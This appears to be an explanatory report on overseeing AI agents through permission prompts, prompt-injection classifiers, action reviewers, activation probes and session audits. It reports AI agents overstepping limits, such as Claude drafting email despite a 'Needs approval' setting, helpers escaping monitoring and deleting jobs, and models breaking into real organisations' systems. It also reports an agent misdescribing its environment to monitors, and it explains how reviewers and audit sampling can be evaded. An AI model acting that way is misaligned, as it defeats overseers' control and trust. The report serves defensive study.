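Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. They classify each system by how the user states a rule, how the software turns the rule into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. A user might choose "always", "once" or "never" from a menu, write a rule in plain language, or say nothing and let an AI model predict the rule from the request. To enforce the policy, the system might use ordinary code, have another model judge each action, or ask the user at the time.

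Only three of the 21 proposals rely on asking the user during the task. Twelve try to reduce the user's work, eleven express their rules in a formal language or something similarly precise, and twelve enforce their rules without leaving the decision to an AI model. None does all three. Combining them is hard because a rule in plain language is easy to write but hard to turn into exact code, and a model that translates it can make mistakes.

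The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Four of them asked the user frequently in at least some cases. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give that approval in advance. When the products did not ask, they tended to rely on automatic review that users could not easily see or control.

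For example, Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked, and the only stricter option was to block the tool entirely.

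ChatGPT's agent mode, the only one of the five that worked through a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before consequential actions, but the user could not decide which actions counted as consequential. The cloud browser that replaced it has settings for site access, so this criticism applies less to OpenAI's current product.

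Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts can lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much access. Two of the proposals they reviewed, IsolateGPT and GAAP, offer a way to ask less often without handing the decision to another model. Both turn each of the user's answers into a rule that ordinary code applies to later requests. A mistaken answer can therefore affect those requests too, so users need a way to change the rule. GAAP lets them do so during a session, but IsolateGPT only between sessions. Most of the other proposals do not clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

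## The case for letting automated classifiers do the reviewing

A classifier can read every page an agent opens and check every action it proposes. It doesn't get tired, so the last page of a long session gets the same check as the first. If the classifier is good enough, people only have to review the cases it can't settle.

Automated review can also be cheap. Zhang and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that detects hidden instructions and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run on a rented graphics processor. A service that runs a million tasks a day, with 50 pages in each, could check all 50 million pages for about $9,000 a day. Reading that many pages each day would take about 437,500 people. The large general-purpose models they tested cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages, which would come to roughly $0.9 million to $9 million a day for the same service,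 so checking every page is only practical with a small model.

A second AI model can help protect an agent even if attackers could fool it too, because looking for attacks is easier than resisting them while doing something else. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models on the same attacked pages, once asking them to say whether the page contained an attack and once asking them to carry out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, the same model flagged the page when asked to look for attacks. Part of this overlap arises because some of the models also flag many harmless pages. Even so, a separate check could have stopped many of the attacks without using a better model.

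### How a page classifier works

A typical page classifier works like this:

1. The agent's software fetches a page and gives the classifier a copy, as text or as a screenshot.
2. If the page is too long for the classifier, the software splits it into chunks.
3. The classifier gives each chunk a score for how likely it is to contain a hidden instruction.
4. The software compares the scores with a threshold that the operator has chosen.
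5. If a score is above the threshold, the software blocks the content, warns the agent, asks a stronger model or asks the user.

Splitting a page into chunks affects the error rates. The original BrowseSafe detector flagged a whole page if it flagged any one chunk, according to the description Zhang and colleagues published with it. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide an instruction in a long page, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm with each added chunk. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and errors in different chunks were independent, it would flag 18% of harmless pages with 20 chunks. Long pages therefore need a stricter threshold for flagging each chunk. Splitting can also cut an instruction into two halves that each look harmless.

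The catch rate also depends on the format in which the classifier reads a page. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on each page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as Markdown, a simplified text format. The best single format gave a catch rate of 73.7%. Flagging a page when any of the three versions looked suspicious raised the rate to 87.7%, although checking more versions also creates more chances for a false alarm.

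Companies respond to a flag in different ways. Parker writes that Chrome prevents the agent from acting on content that the classifier judges to be a deliberate attack, so a false alarm can stop a legitimate task. The classifier adds little delay because it runs while the agent's model works out its next action.

Anthropic's auto mode takes a milder approach to suspicious content. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it adds a warning next to the content, telling the agent to distrust it and return to what the user asked for. The agent can still use the rest of the page, which is helpful if the page is an article about prompt injection. But the warning works only if the agent follows it, and the attacker is trying to mislead that same agent.

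Perplexity, the company behind BrowseSafe, uses a fast classifier to check all web content and passes uncertain cases to a larger reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. The company then uses the borderline cases to retrain the system. The software could also show the suspicious passage to the user, which makes sense when the user has information the classifier lacks, such as whether a colleague really wrote a comment.

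Checking a page before an agent reads it takes time, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that the delay is worth it, because once an agent has followed a planted instruction to send data somewhere, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. The article adds that a small, fast model can do the checking.

### Training on pairs of pages

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors, one for text and one for screenshots of full pages. Each has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Zhang and colleagues made both by training copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general-purpose model, on pages from BrowseSafe++.

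Ordinary web pages are full of harmless instructions, such as "click here" on a button or "enter your password" on a help page. A detector has to learn to ignore these, but it can easily learn to rely on an irrelevant feature instead. If most attacked pages in the training data are forum threads and most harmless ones are news articles, the detector can score well by flagging forums. Perplexity saw signs of this kind of problem in 2025, when three harmless passages that resembled prompts reduced accuracy in its tests from 90% to 81%.

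The researchers dealt with this by training on 29,500 of the benchmark's pairs, each made up of an attacked page, *x*⁺, and its clean copy, *x*⁻. For each pair, training reduces this loss, a number that measures how wrong the detector is:

L = ½ [BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

Here *f*(*x*) is the detector's raw score for a page, and a positive score means an attack is more likely than not. The part in square brackets is the classification error. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the score moves towards the wrong answer. It equals ln(1 + e^(−*f*)) for the attacked page and ln(1 + e^*f*) for the clean page.

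The other term compares the two pages' scores. Softplus(*z*) is ln(1 + e^*z*), which is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large. The penalty is therefore small only if the attacked page scores well above the clean one. The margin *m* sets how large the gap should be, and λ sets the term's weight.

Take a forum page, with *m* = 2 and λ = 1 chosen for illustration. A badly trained detector has learned to distrust forums and gives the attacked page a score of 3 and the clean page 2.5:

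| Scores (attacked, clean) | Classification error | Pair term | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 and 2.5 | 1.31 | 1.70 | 3.02 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Scoring all forum pages as more suspicious doesn't reduce the detector's loss. If the forum layout adds the same amount to the scores of an attacked page and its clean copy, that amount cancels out in the pair term. Higher scores for forums don't reduce the classification error either, because every topic and layout appears equally often in attacked and clean pages. Only the planted text differs consistently, so the detector has to learn from that. The classification error is still necessary because a deployed detector has no clean copy to compare with and must classify each page on its own.

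For text, the researchers trained the detector on the part of the page around the instruction and the matching part of the clean copy. The text detector scored higher overall than all 16 models they compared it with. Pairing them stops the detector from using the surrounding page as a shortcut, but it can still rely too heavily on the wording of the attacks in its training data.

### How an action reviewer works

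An action reviewer compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. In the hotel example, the reviewer could block the agent from submitting the form even if the reviewer itself hadn't read the planted review.

Reviewing every click with a large model would be slow, so ordinary software first lets through actions that seem safe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs no review for a fixed list of actions that only read or search, or for edits to most files in the user's project. The model reviews other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, unless the user has set a specific rule for them.

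The review has two stages. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second reduced it to 0.4%.

The second check also let more bad actions through. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that the reviewer missed rose from 6.6% after the first check to 17% after both. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does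 not clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

### What the reviewer is allowed to read

Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes most other material. It leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It also leaves out tool outputs, which are the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of web pages. An attacker's text usually arrives in these outputs, so removing them makes the reviewer much harder to deceive.

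Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Removing so much leaves the reviewer without information it needs to check some actions. If a user asks for the cheapest hotel with good reviews, the reviewer can't check whether the chosen hotel is the cheapest, because the prices are on pages it never receives. Claude Code has a similar problem with file deletions. When the name of the folder to delete comes only from an earlier tool output, Anthropic has the reviewer block the command until the user or the agent writes out the exact location.

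OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, the action reviewer in its coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information, though it rarely does. This context makes it easier to understand why the agent wants to take an action, but it may let an attacker's text reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

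Google's User Alignment Critic, which Parker describes, is closer to Anthropic's design. It receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. A version of it also checks whether a new website is relevant before the agent goes there. A fixed rule in Chrome limits URLs written by the model to known, public ones, which reduces the risk that a link will carry private data to an attacker.

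| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review | Google's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original use | Coding | Coding | Browsing |
| Actions reviewed | Those that fixed rules don't settle | Requests to leave the sandbox | Each proposed action |
| Tool outputs or web content | Withheld | Relevant tool outputs included | Unfiltered web content withheld |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included | Receives only action metadata |
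| When control can return to a person | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After repeated refusals |

Withholding web pages from a reviewer doesn't fully isolate it from attackers. The agent may copy an attacker's words into a web address or a form, and the reviewer sees these as part of the action. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly".

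When a main agent delegates a task to a helper agent, the helper's reviewer sees what looks like an instruction from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while the user's original words are still available. It reviews the helper's actions again at the end, in case the helper was misled by something it read.

None of this helps when the attacker's instructions come from the user. During a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that included a request to send out cloud login details. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The user had apparently asked for the action, so a reviewer that relies on the user's wishes had no reason to object. Anthropic concluded that only fixed limits on the files and websites an agent can reach would have stopped this.

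### What happens after a refusal

A refusal doesn't usually end the task. All three systems let the agent look for another way to do what the user wants, so a false alarm may add only one attempt. Codex also tells the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround. If there is no safer option, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

Limits on repeated refusals matter because a misled agent might keep trying. Suppose a reviewer refuses a harmful action 90% of the time, and the agent rewords its request after every refusal. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 88% with 20 attempts, but only 27% with three.

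The user can sometimes overrule the reviewer. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the approval doesn't cover similar actions and the reviewer can still refuse. Claude Code lets the user retry a blocked action with manual approval. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

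### How Auto-review performed at OpenAI

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It must ask for permission to do anything outside those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how Auto-review handled these requests inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions:

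| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a person would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. The researchers say Auto-review generally stops for human approval about 200 times less often. Auto-review uses a separate model call because the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it can treat a request for permission as another obstacle.

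The snapshot shows how much work Auto-review saves, but not how many dangerous actions it catches. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been harmful, and some of the seven refusals may have been false alarms. In a separate sample of requests that users had already approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The 0.9% it refused could have been harmless requests or dangerous ones that users had missed.

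OpenAI measured the catch rate on artificial cases because dangerous actions were rare in its own records. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unwanted data transfers, weakened security settings and changes that users could not undo. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by hidden instructions when the attacker wanted to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. This figure fell to 90.2% when attacks that deleted or altered data were included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not very serious.

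They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also never checks what happens inside the sandbox, and a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor can also use the internal activity of the agent's model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and patterns in these numbers can indicate what it is about to do. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used such patterns to predict when an agent was about to act without permission.

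Researchers created pairs of simulated tasks that differed in only one fact, such as whether a manager had approved a data export. For each action, they recorded the model's internal activity after it finished reasoning but before it wrote the action. They fitted a simple formula, *f* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the recorded activity, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. The training data included the same actions with and without permission, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising risky types of action.

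When the score is too high, the software holds the action back. The first time, it makes the model rewrite its turn while adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, a technique known as steering. The researchers found the pattern by comparing the model's activity when it broke a rule and when it didn't, starting from the same point in a task. If the detector flags another action later, the software asks an approver before running it.

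Every action needs this check. When the researchers steered a single turn of Gemma-4, an open model from Google, 70% of the violations this prevented happened later anyway. They then restarted tasks from just before a violation and used steering followed by approval requests. The share of tasks with a violation fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all the permitted work. The approver in this test was simulated and knew the rules. A further analysis of recorded requests found that another AI model could replace it if a person handled the unclear cases, which made up 25% of the requests.

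Hidden instructions were harder to detect. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, the detector initially missed the attacks. The planted instructions were signed in the user's name, and the model treated them as genuine. The detector seems to pick up the model's belief that an action is forbidden, so it can't catch an attack that has convinced the model the action is allowed.

The researchers recalibrated the detector on 29 AgentDojo tasks and tested it on 68 others. The attack success rate fell from 11.7% to 5.7% on Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% on gpt-oss. Gemma-4 completed 63.7% of ordinary tasks both with and without the protection. This is a real improvement, but too many attacks still succeeded for the method to work as the only defence.

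The main advantage of monitoring a model's internal activity is speed. Checking an action takes 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor, while a language model that reads the agent's reasoning takes 33 seconds per call. The two were about equally good at preventing violations, so monitoring internal activity is most promising as a quick first check. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could learn to avoid detection.

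### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments because it could still allow risky actions. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

Anthropic cited several tests to support the change, including one in which auto mode blocked dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. The newest versions of Claude Code also start most interactive sessions in auto mode on other plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes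 changes to live systems themselves.

Most of the evidence for action reviewers comes from coding agents, and review could be harder for web agents. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A web agent has no equivalent sandbox, since almost everything it does involves someone else's website. Programmers can often undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version of the file, but a web agent can't take back a message or a leaked card number.

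Web actions can also be harder to interpret. The effect of a command to delete a folder is clear from the command itself, but a click at a certain point on the screen could open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The reviewer needs information from the page to know what the click does, but Anthropic and Google try to keep that information away from their reviewers.

Some of the work applies directly to browsing. Auto-review can judge requests to open a new website, and Anthropic's default settings instruct Claude Code's reviewer to block browser actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to another site. Anthropic's browser tests of auto mode are also encouraging. Google designed its critic for browsing, but Parker doesn't give its catch rate or false-alarm rate.

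## The case for auditing a sample of finished sessions

A confirmation prompt interrupts the user, and an automated reviewer can delay or block a legitimate task. An audit does neither because it happens after the session ends. That is too late to stop a bad action, but the auditor can read the whole session and take time over anything odd.

An audit can also measure what the other two methods miss. Suppose a classifier flags 80 sessions in a month and all 80 are attacks. The operator still doesn't know whether there were 80 attacks that month or 8,000, because nobody has looked at the sessions the classifier passed. Confirmation prompts have the same problem, since a user who approves a bad action usually doesn't know it was bad. To estimate how many attacks were missed, someone has to review a random sample of all sessions, including those that passed every other check.

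*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that domain experts regularly inspect a sample of sessions, because many failures, like the theft in the hotel example, are visible in an agent's steps but not in its final output.

Users can check finished work themselves, but they have little time for it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers did review work afterwards, but they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An auditor whose job is to find failures has more reason to review the work thoroughly.

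### How many sessions to review

Let *p* be the base rate of bad sessions, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *n* the number of sessions in a random sample. Each session has a probability *pd* of being bad and of the reviewer noticing. The chance of finding at least one bad session is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

| Base rate | Chance of a find in 500 sessions (*d* = 1) | Sessions needed for a 95% chance (*d* = 1) | Sessions needed for a 95% chance (*d* = 0.5) |
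|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

If an auditor spends 15 minutes on each session, 500 sessions take 125 hours and 30,000 take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The formula doesn't include the total number of sessions, so a service with 100 million sessions needs the same size sample as one with a million. As a service grows, it therefore needs to audit a smaller share of its sessions.

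Audits work best on common failures. OpenAI's test of Operator's model without safeguards found an error rate of 13%. If real sessions had the same rate, a perfect reviewer of 500 sessions would find about 65 with errors and could estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. The same audit would probably miss an attack that affects one session in 10,000.

A clean audit still provides some information, which the rule of three summarises. If a perfect reviewer finds no bad sessions among *n*, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the base rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from asking which base rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

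(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a reviewer finds no bad sessions in a sample of 500, the upper limit on the share of bad sessions is 0.6%. A service with a million sessions a day could still have up to 6,000 bad ones. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad sessions, the limit doubles to 1.2%.

The catch rate of human reviewers is rarely known, and it can be lower than their employers expect. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. An operator can test auditors by mixing in sessions that contain planted attacks. If an auditor finds 18 of 20, the best estimate of *d* is 0.9, though a result from such a small test is consistent with anything from about 0.68 to 0.99. Real attacks may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

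The formula also does not account for false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 contains about three bad sessions. A reviewer who wrongly reports one harmless session in 1,000 would add about 30 more, and the operator's estimate would be about 11 times the true rate. A second reviewer can correct most of these errors with little work, because there are only about 33 reports to check.

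### Reviewing risky sessions more often

An auditor can find bad sessions much faster by starting where they are most likely to be. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises researchers to oversample rare but important categories. It also suggests looking at runs that hit errors or limits, and at successful runs that finished in suspiciously few steps.

Suppose a service has a million sessions, 100 of them bad. A classifier flags 1% of the sessions, and these contain 80 of the bad ones:

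| | Sessions | Bad sessions | Base rate | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 125 | 373 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 20 | 1 in 49,500 | about 148,000 |
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Reviewing flagged sessions is about 80 times more efficient than reviewing a sample of all sessions. But an operator that audited only flagged sessions would never learn about the 20 attacks the classifier missed. It also couldn't know that the classifier catches 80% of attacks, because that figure depends on how many it misses. If attackers switched to a method the classifier doesn't recognise, the flagged sessions might even look safer than before.

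*Sentry* (2026) describes a system that watches for failures during an agent's run and intervenes. Human reviewers examined 113 stretches of activity in which the system had intervened and 87 in which it had not, so they could count missed failures as well as false alarms. They judged its decision correct in 86.0% of cases. This percentage depends on the mix of the two groups in the sample, so it would not carry over to a service where interventions were much rarer.

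Anthropic varies its sampling rates by risk when it monitors its own staff's use of AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, lists the rates. One automated monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent software. Another reads 25% of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. Another automated stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to human researchers.

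Risk weighting works only if the operator is right about where the risk is. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, where the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading any particular item.

### Weighting the results

Unequal sampling makes the raw results misleading. Suppose auditors review 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged sessions and 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. They would expect to find about eight bad sessions among the 2,000, or 0.4%, which is 40 times the true rate.

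To correct this, the auditors count each bad session they find as 1/π sessions, where π is the probability that they would select it. They reviewed one in ten flagged sessions and one in 990 unflagged sessions, so a bad session counts as ten if it was flagged and 990 if it wasn't. The sum of these weights is the estimated total number of bad sessions.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated audits would equal the true number of bad sessions, as long as reviewers recognise them and every session has some chance of selection. A bad session adds 1/π to the total with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it contributes π × 1/π = 1 on average. If the auditors never drew from the unflagged group, π would be zero there and the estimate would average 80 instead of 100.

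A single audit can still be far off. About 98% of the time, the 1,000 unflagged sessions would contain no attack, and the estimate would be around 80. About 2% of the time, they would contain one, and the estimate would jump to around 1,070. By the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 with no attacks is consistent with up to 2,970 missed attacks among the 990,000 sessions. To lower that limit to 20, the auditors would have to review about 148,500 sessions and find no attacks. An audit can estimate how many attacks a classifier misses, but when attacks are very rare, a precise estimate requires more reviews than most operators could do.

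Random sampling also reduces privacy because it exposes the emails, purchases and documents of people whose sessions gave no cause for suspicion. An operator could sample only the sessions of users who agree to it, but the estimate would then apply only to those users.

### What a session record must contain

An auditor can find only errors that can be identified from the session record. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers of failed runs used the ordered list of actions, screenshots from before and after each action, URL changes, the agent's analyses and memory updates, and its final response. They looked for the "first consequential error", meaning the earliest step, omission or unsupported belief that made the task much less likely to succeed. They flagged unclear cases for a second review.

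Those reviewers were studying why agents fail at tasks, and an audit for attacks needs some different material. It must include successful runs, since the hotel agent did make the booking. A suitable record would contain:

| Part of the record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The user's request, later messages and answers to prompts | To judge what the user wanted and approved |
| The exact input the model received at each step | To find hidden instructions, even if the page has changed |
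| Every action, with its destination and the data sent | To find actions outside the request |
| The state of accounts and files before and after | To see what the actions changed |
| The scores and decisions of automated reviewers | To measure their errors |
| The probability of selecting the session | To weight the results |

The same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the state of the system. For example, a promotional email is fine unless its recipient has unsubscribed. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of business agents, sorts risks by where they become observable. It lists 100 of the 154 risky items in its core set as observable in the state of the system, and the rest in outputs or actions.

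The agent should not write the record itself. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test system that takes evidence only from channels the agent can't manipulate. The software around the agent logs every tool call, resource use, message between components and change of state, and takes snapshots before and after the run. A web agent's browser could keep a similar log.

Records are most likely to be missing where controls have failed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* retells a case from Anthropic in which an employee's agent started helper agents that ran outside the monitoring system, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. In another case, a setting that switched off safety classifiers for contractors also stopped the system from logging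 what the classifiers would have flagged. The gap lasted nearly a year, and Anthropic could investigate it only because it had kept transcripts of the conversations.

### Shortening the reading with summaries

A full record can be very long. *Seven simple steps* suggests reading just the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them, but this could miss the theft in the hotel example, which happens in the middle.

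Another option is to have a model summarise the record. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic did this when it let Claude operate computers:

1. A model summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
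2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It cites typical interactions as evidence.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines which reports people see.
4. If a human reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The second level of summary can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button, for example, may be part of a website test or one of thousands of fake clicks meant to defraud advertisers. The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them. Sumers and colleagues argue that this matters because having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical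 at scale.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. Allowing for minor defects, they rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These are good results, especially for a model from 2024. But the system was meant to find users who misuse Claude, and in a prompt injection attack the user is the victim. For the hotel session, the summary "The user booked a hotel in Lisbon within budget" would be accurate and nearly complete but omit the theft.

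Ordinary software could reduce this risk by copying every purchase, message and form submission from the record into the summary, so that the model can't omit one. Grouping summaries by website as well as by user would also help, because it would show when hundreds of agents had made the same odd form submission after reading the same page. Any one of those submissions might look like a mistake on its own.

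The text that the summarising model reads can also deceive it. Sumers and colleagues keep the model's exact prompt secret to make attacks harder. The agent's own account can mislead a monitor too. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a session would have missed a serious incident because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated descriptions of the real internet as a simulation. A summary for auditors should therefore separate what the agent did from what it said about its actions.

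### Searching old sessions for a new problem

Stored records also let an operator look for a problem that nobody knew about when the sessions ran. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, it had found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was from April. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

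Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random audit of 500 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including any of the six. An automated search of every record works much better than a sample for a failure this rare, provided the operator knows what to look for.

The search also has to include the right records. Anthropic later discovered that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. The review found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A random sample from a complete list of sessions is a useful check on such a search, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a bad session looks like.

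### When attackers know the sampling rule

Attackers may learn how an operator chooses sessions to audit. If auditors review only purchases above €100, an attacker can steal €99 without being reviewed. Researchers study this problem as an audit game, in which a defender chooses an audit policy and an attacker responds to it.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the attacker knows the policy, including the probability of each audit, but not which audits will take place. A policy that works under this assumption doesn't need to be kept secret. One of the paper's examples is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason.

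Suppose an auditor can check one of two websites each day. An attacker can make €90 on site A or €30 on site B if the auditor doesn't check that site, and nothing if the auditor does.

| Audit policy | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Always check A | B | €30.00 |
| Check each half the time | A | €45.00 |
| Check A 75% of the time and B 25% | Either | €22.50 |

The best policy checks the more valuable target more often, but not every time. Blocki and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under the optimal policy, the targets that might be audited are normally equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender never audits targets that are not worth attacking anyway.

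Their model also includes punishment. If *q* is the probability of an audit, *g*ₐ the attacker's gain when an audit takes place, *g*ᵤ the gain when none does, and *x* the penalty, the attacker expects to gain

*q*(*g*ₐ − *x*) + (1 − *q*)*g*ᵤ.

A hospital employee might make €100 by misusing a record, but if an audit caught the misuse, the employee would make nothing and lose a job worth €50,000. An audit rate of just over 0.2% makes the misuse unprofitable. An anonymous attacker on the web who steals €100 might lose only a €10 domain name, and deterring them would take an audit rate of about 91%. If the attacker also keeps the €100 after an audit, no audit rate is high enough. Audits can therefore deter employees and known business partners, but they probably do little to deter strangers who plant instructions in web pages.

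Later work makes the model more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors who can each check only certain targets, just as a web auditor may read only some of the languages that agents encounter. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for several settings, but leaves open what to do when verification is noisy or partial. Verification of web sessions is normally like this, because a reviewer can study a bad session and still miss the attack.

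Even if it deters no one, random sampling makes large attacks hard to hide. If a planted page misleads agents in 1,000 sessions and the operator audits a random 0.2% of all sessions, the sample has about an 86% chance of including at least one of them. An attacker who targets a single session has a 99.8% chance of avoiding the audit.

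## Do people notice a bad action when asked?

OpenAI's estimate of what confirmation prompts achieved in Operator is right only if users caught about 98% of the mistakes they were shown. In recent experiments with approval prompts, people caught between 14% and 76% of bad actions. If an agent asks 92% of the time, as Operator did, users with those catch rates would stop between 13% and 70% of bad actions. The range is wide partly because the experiments tested very different situations.

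### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor had hired them for a coding study in a test environment, where they had to approve or refuse permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

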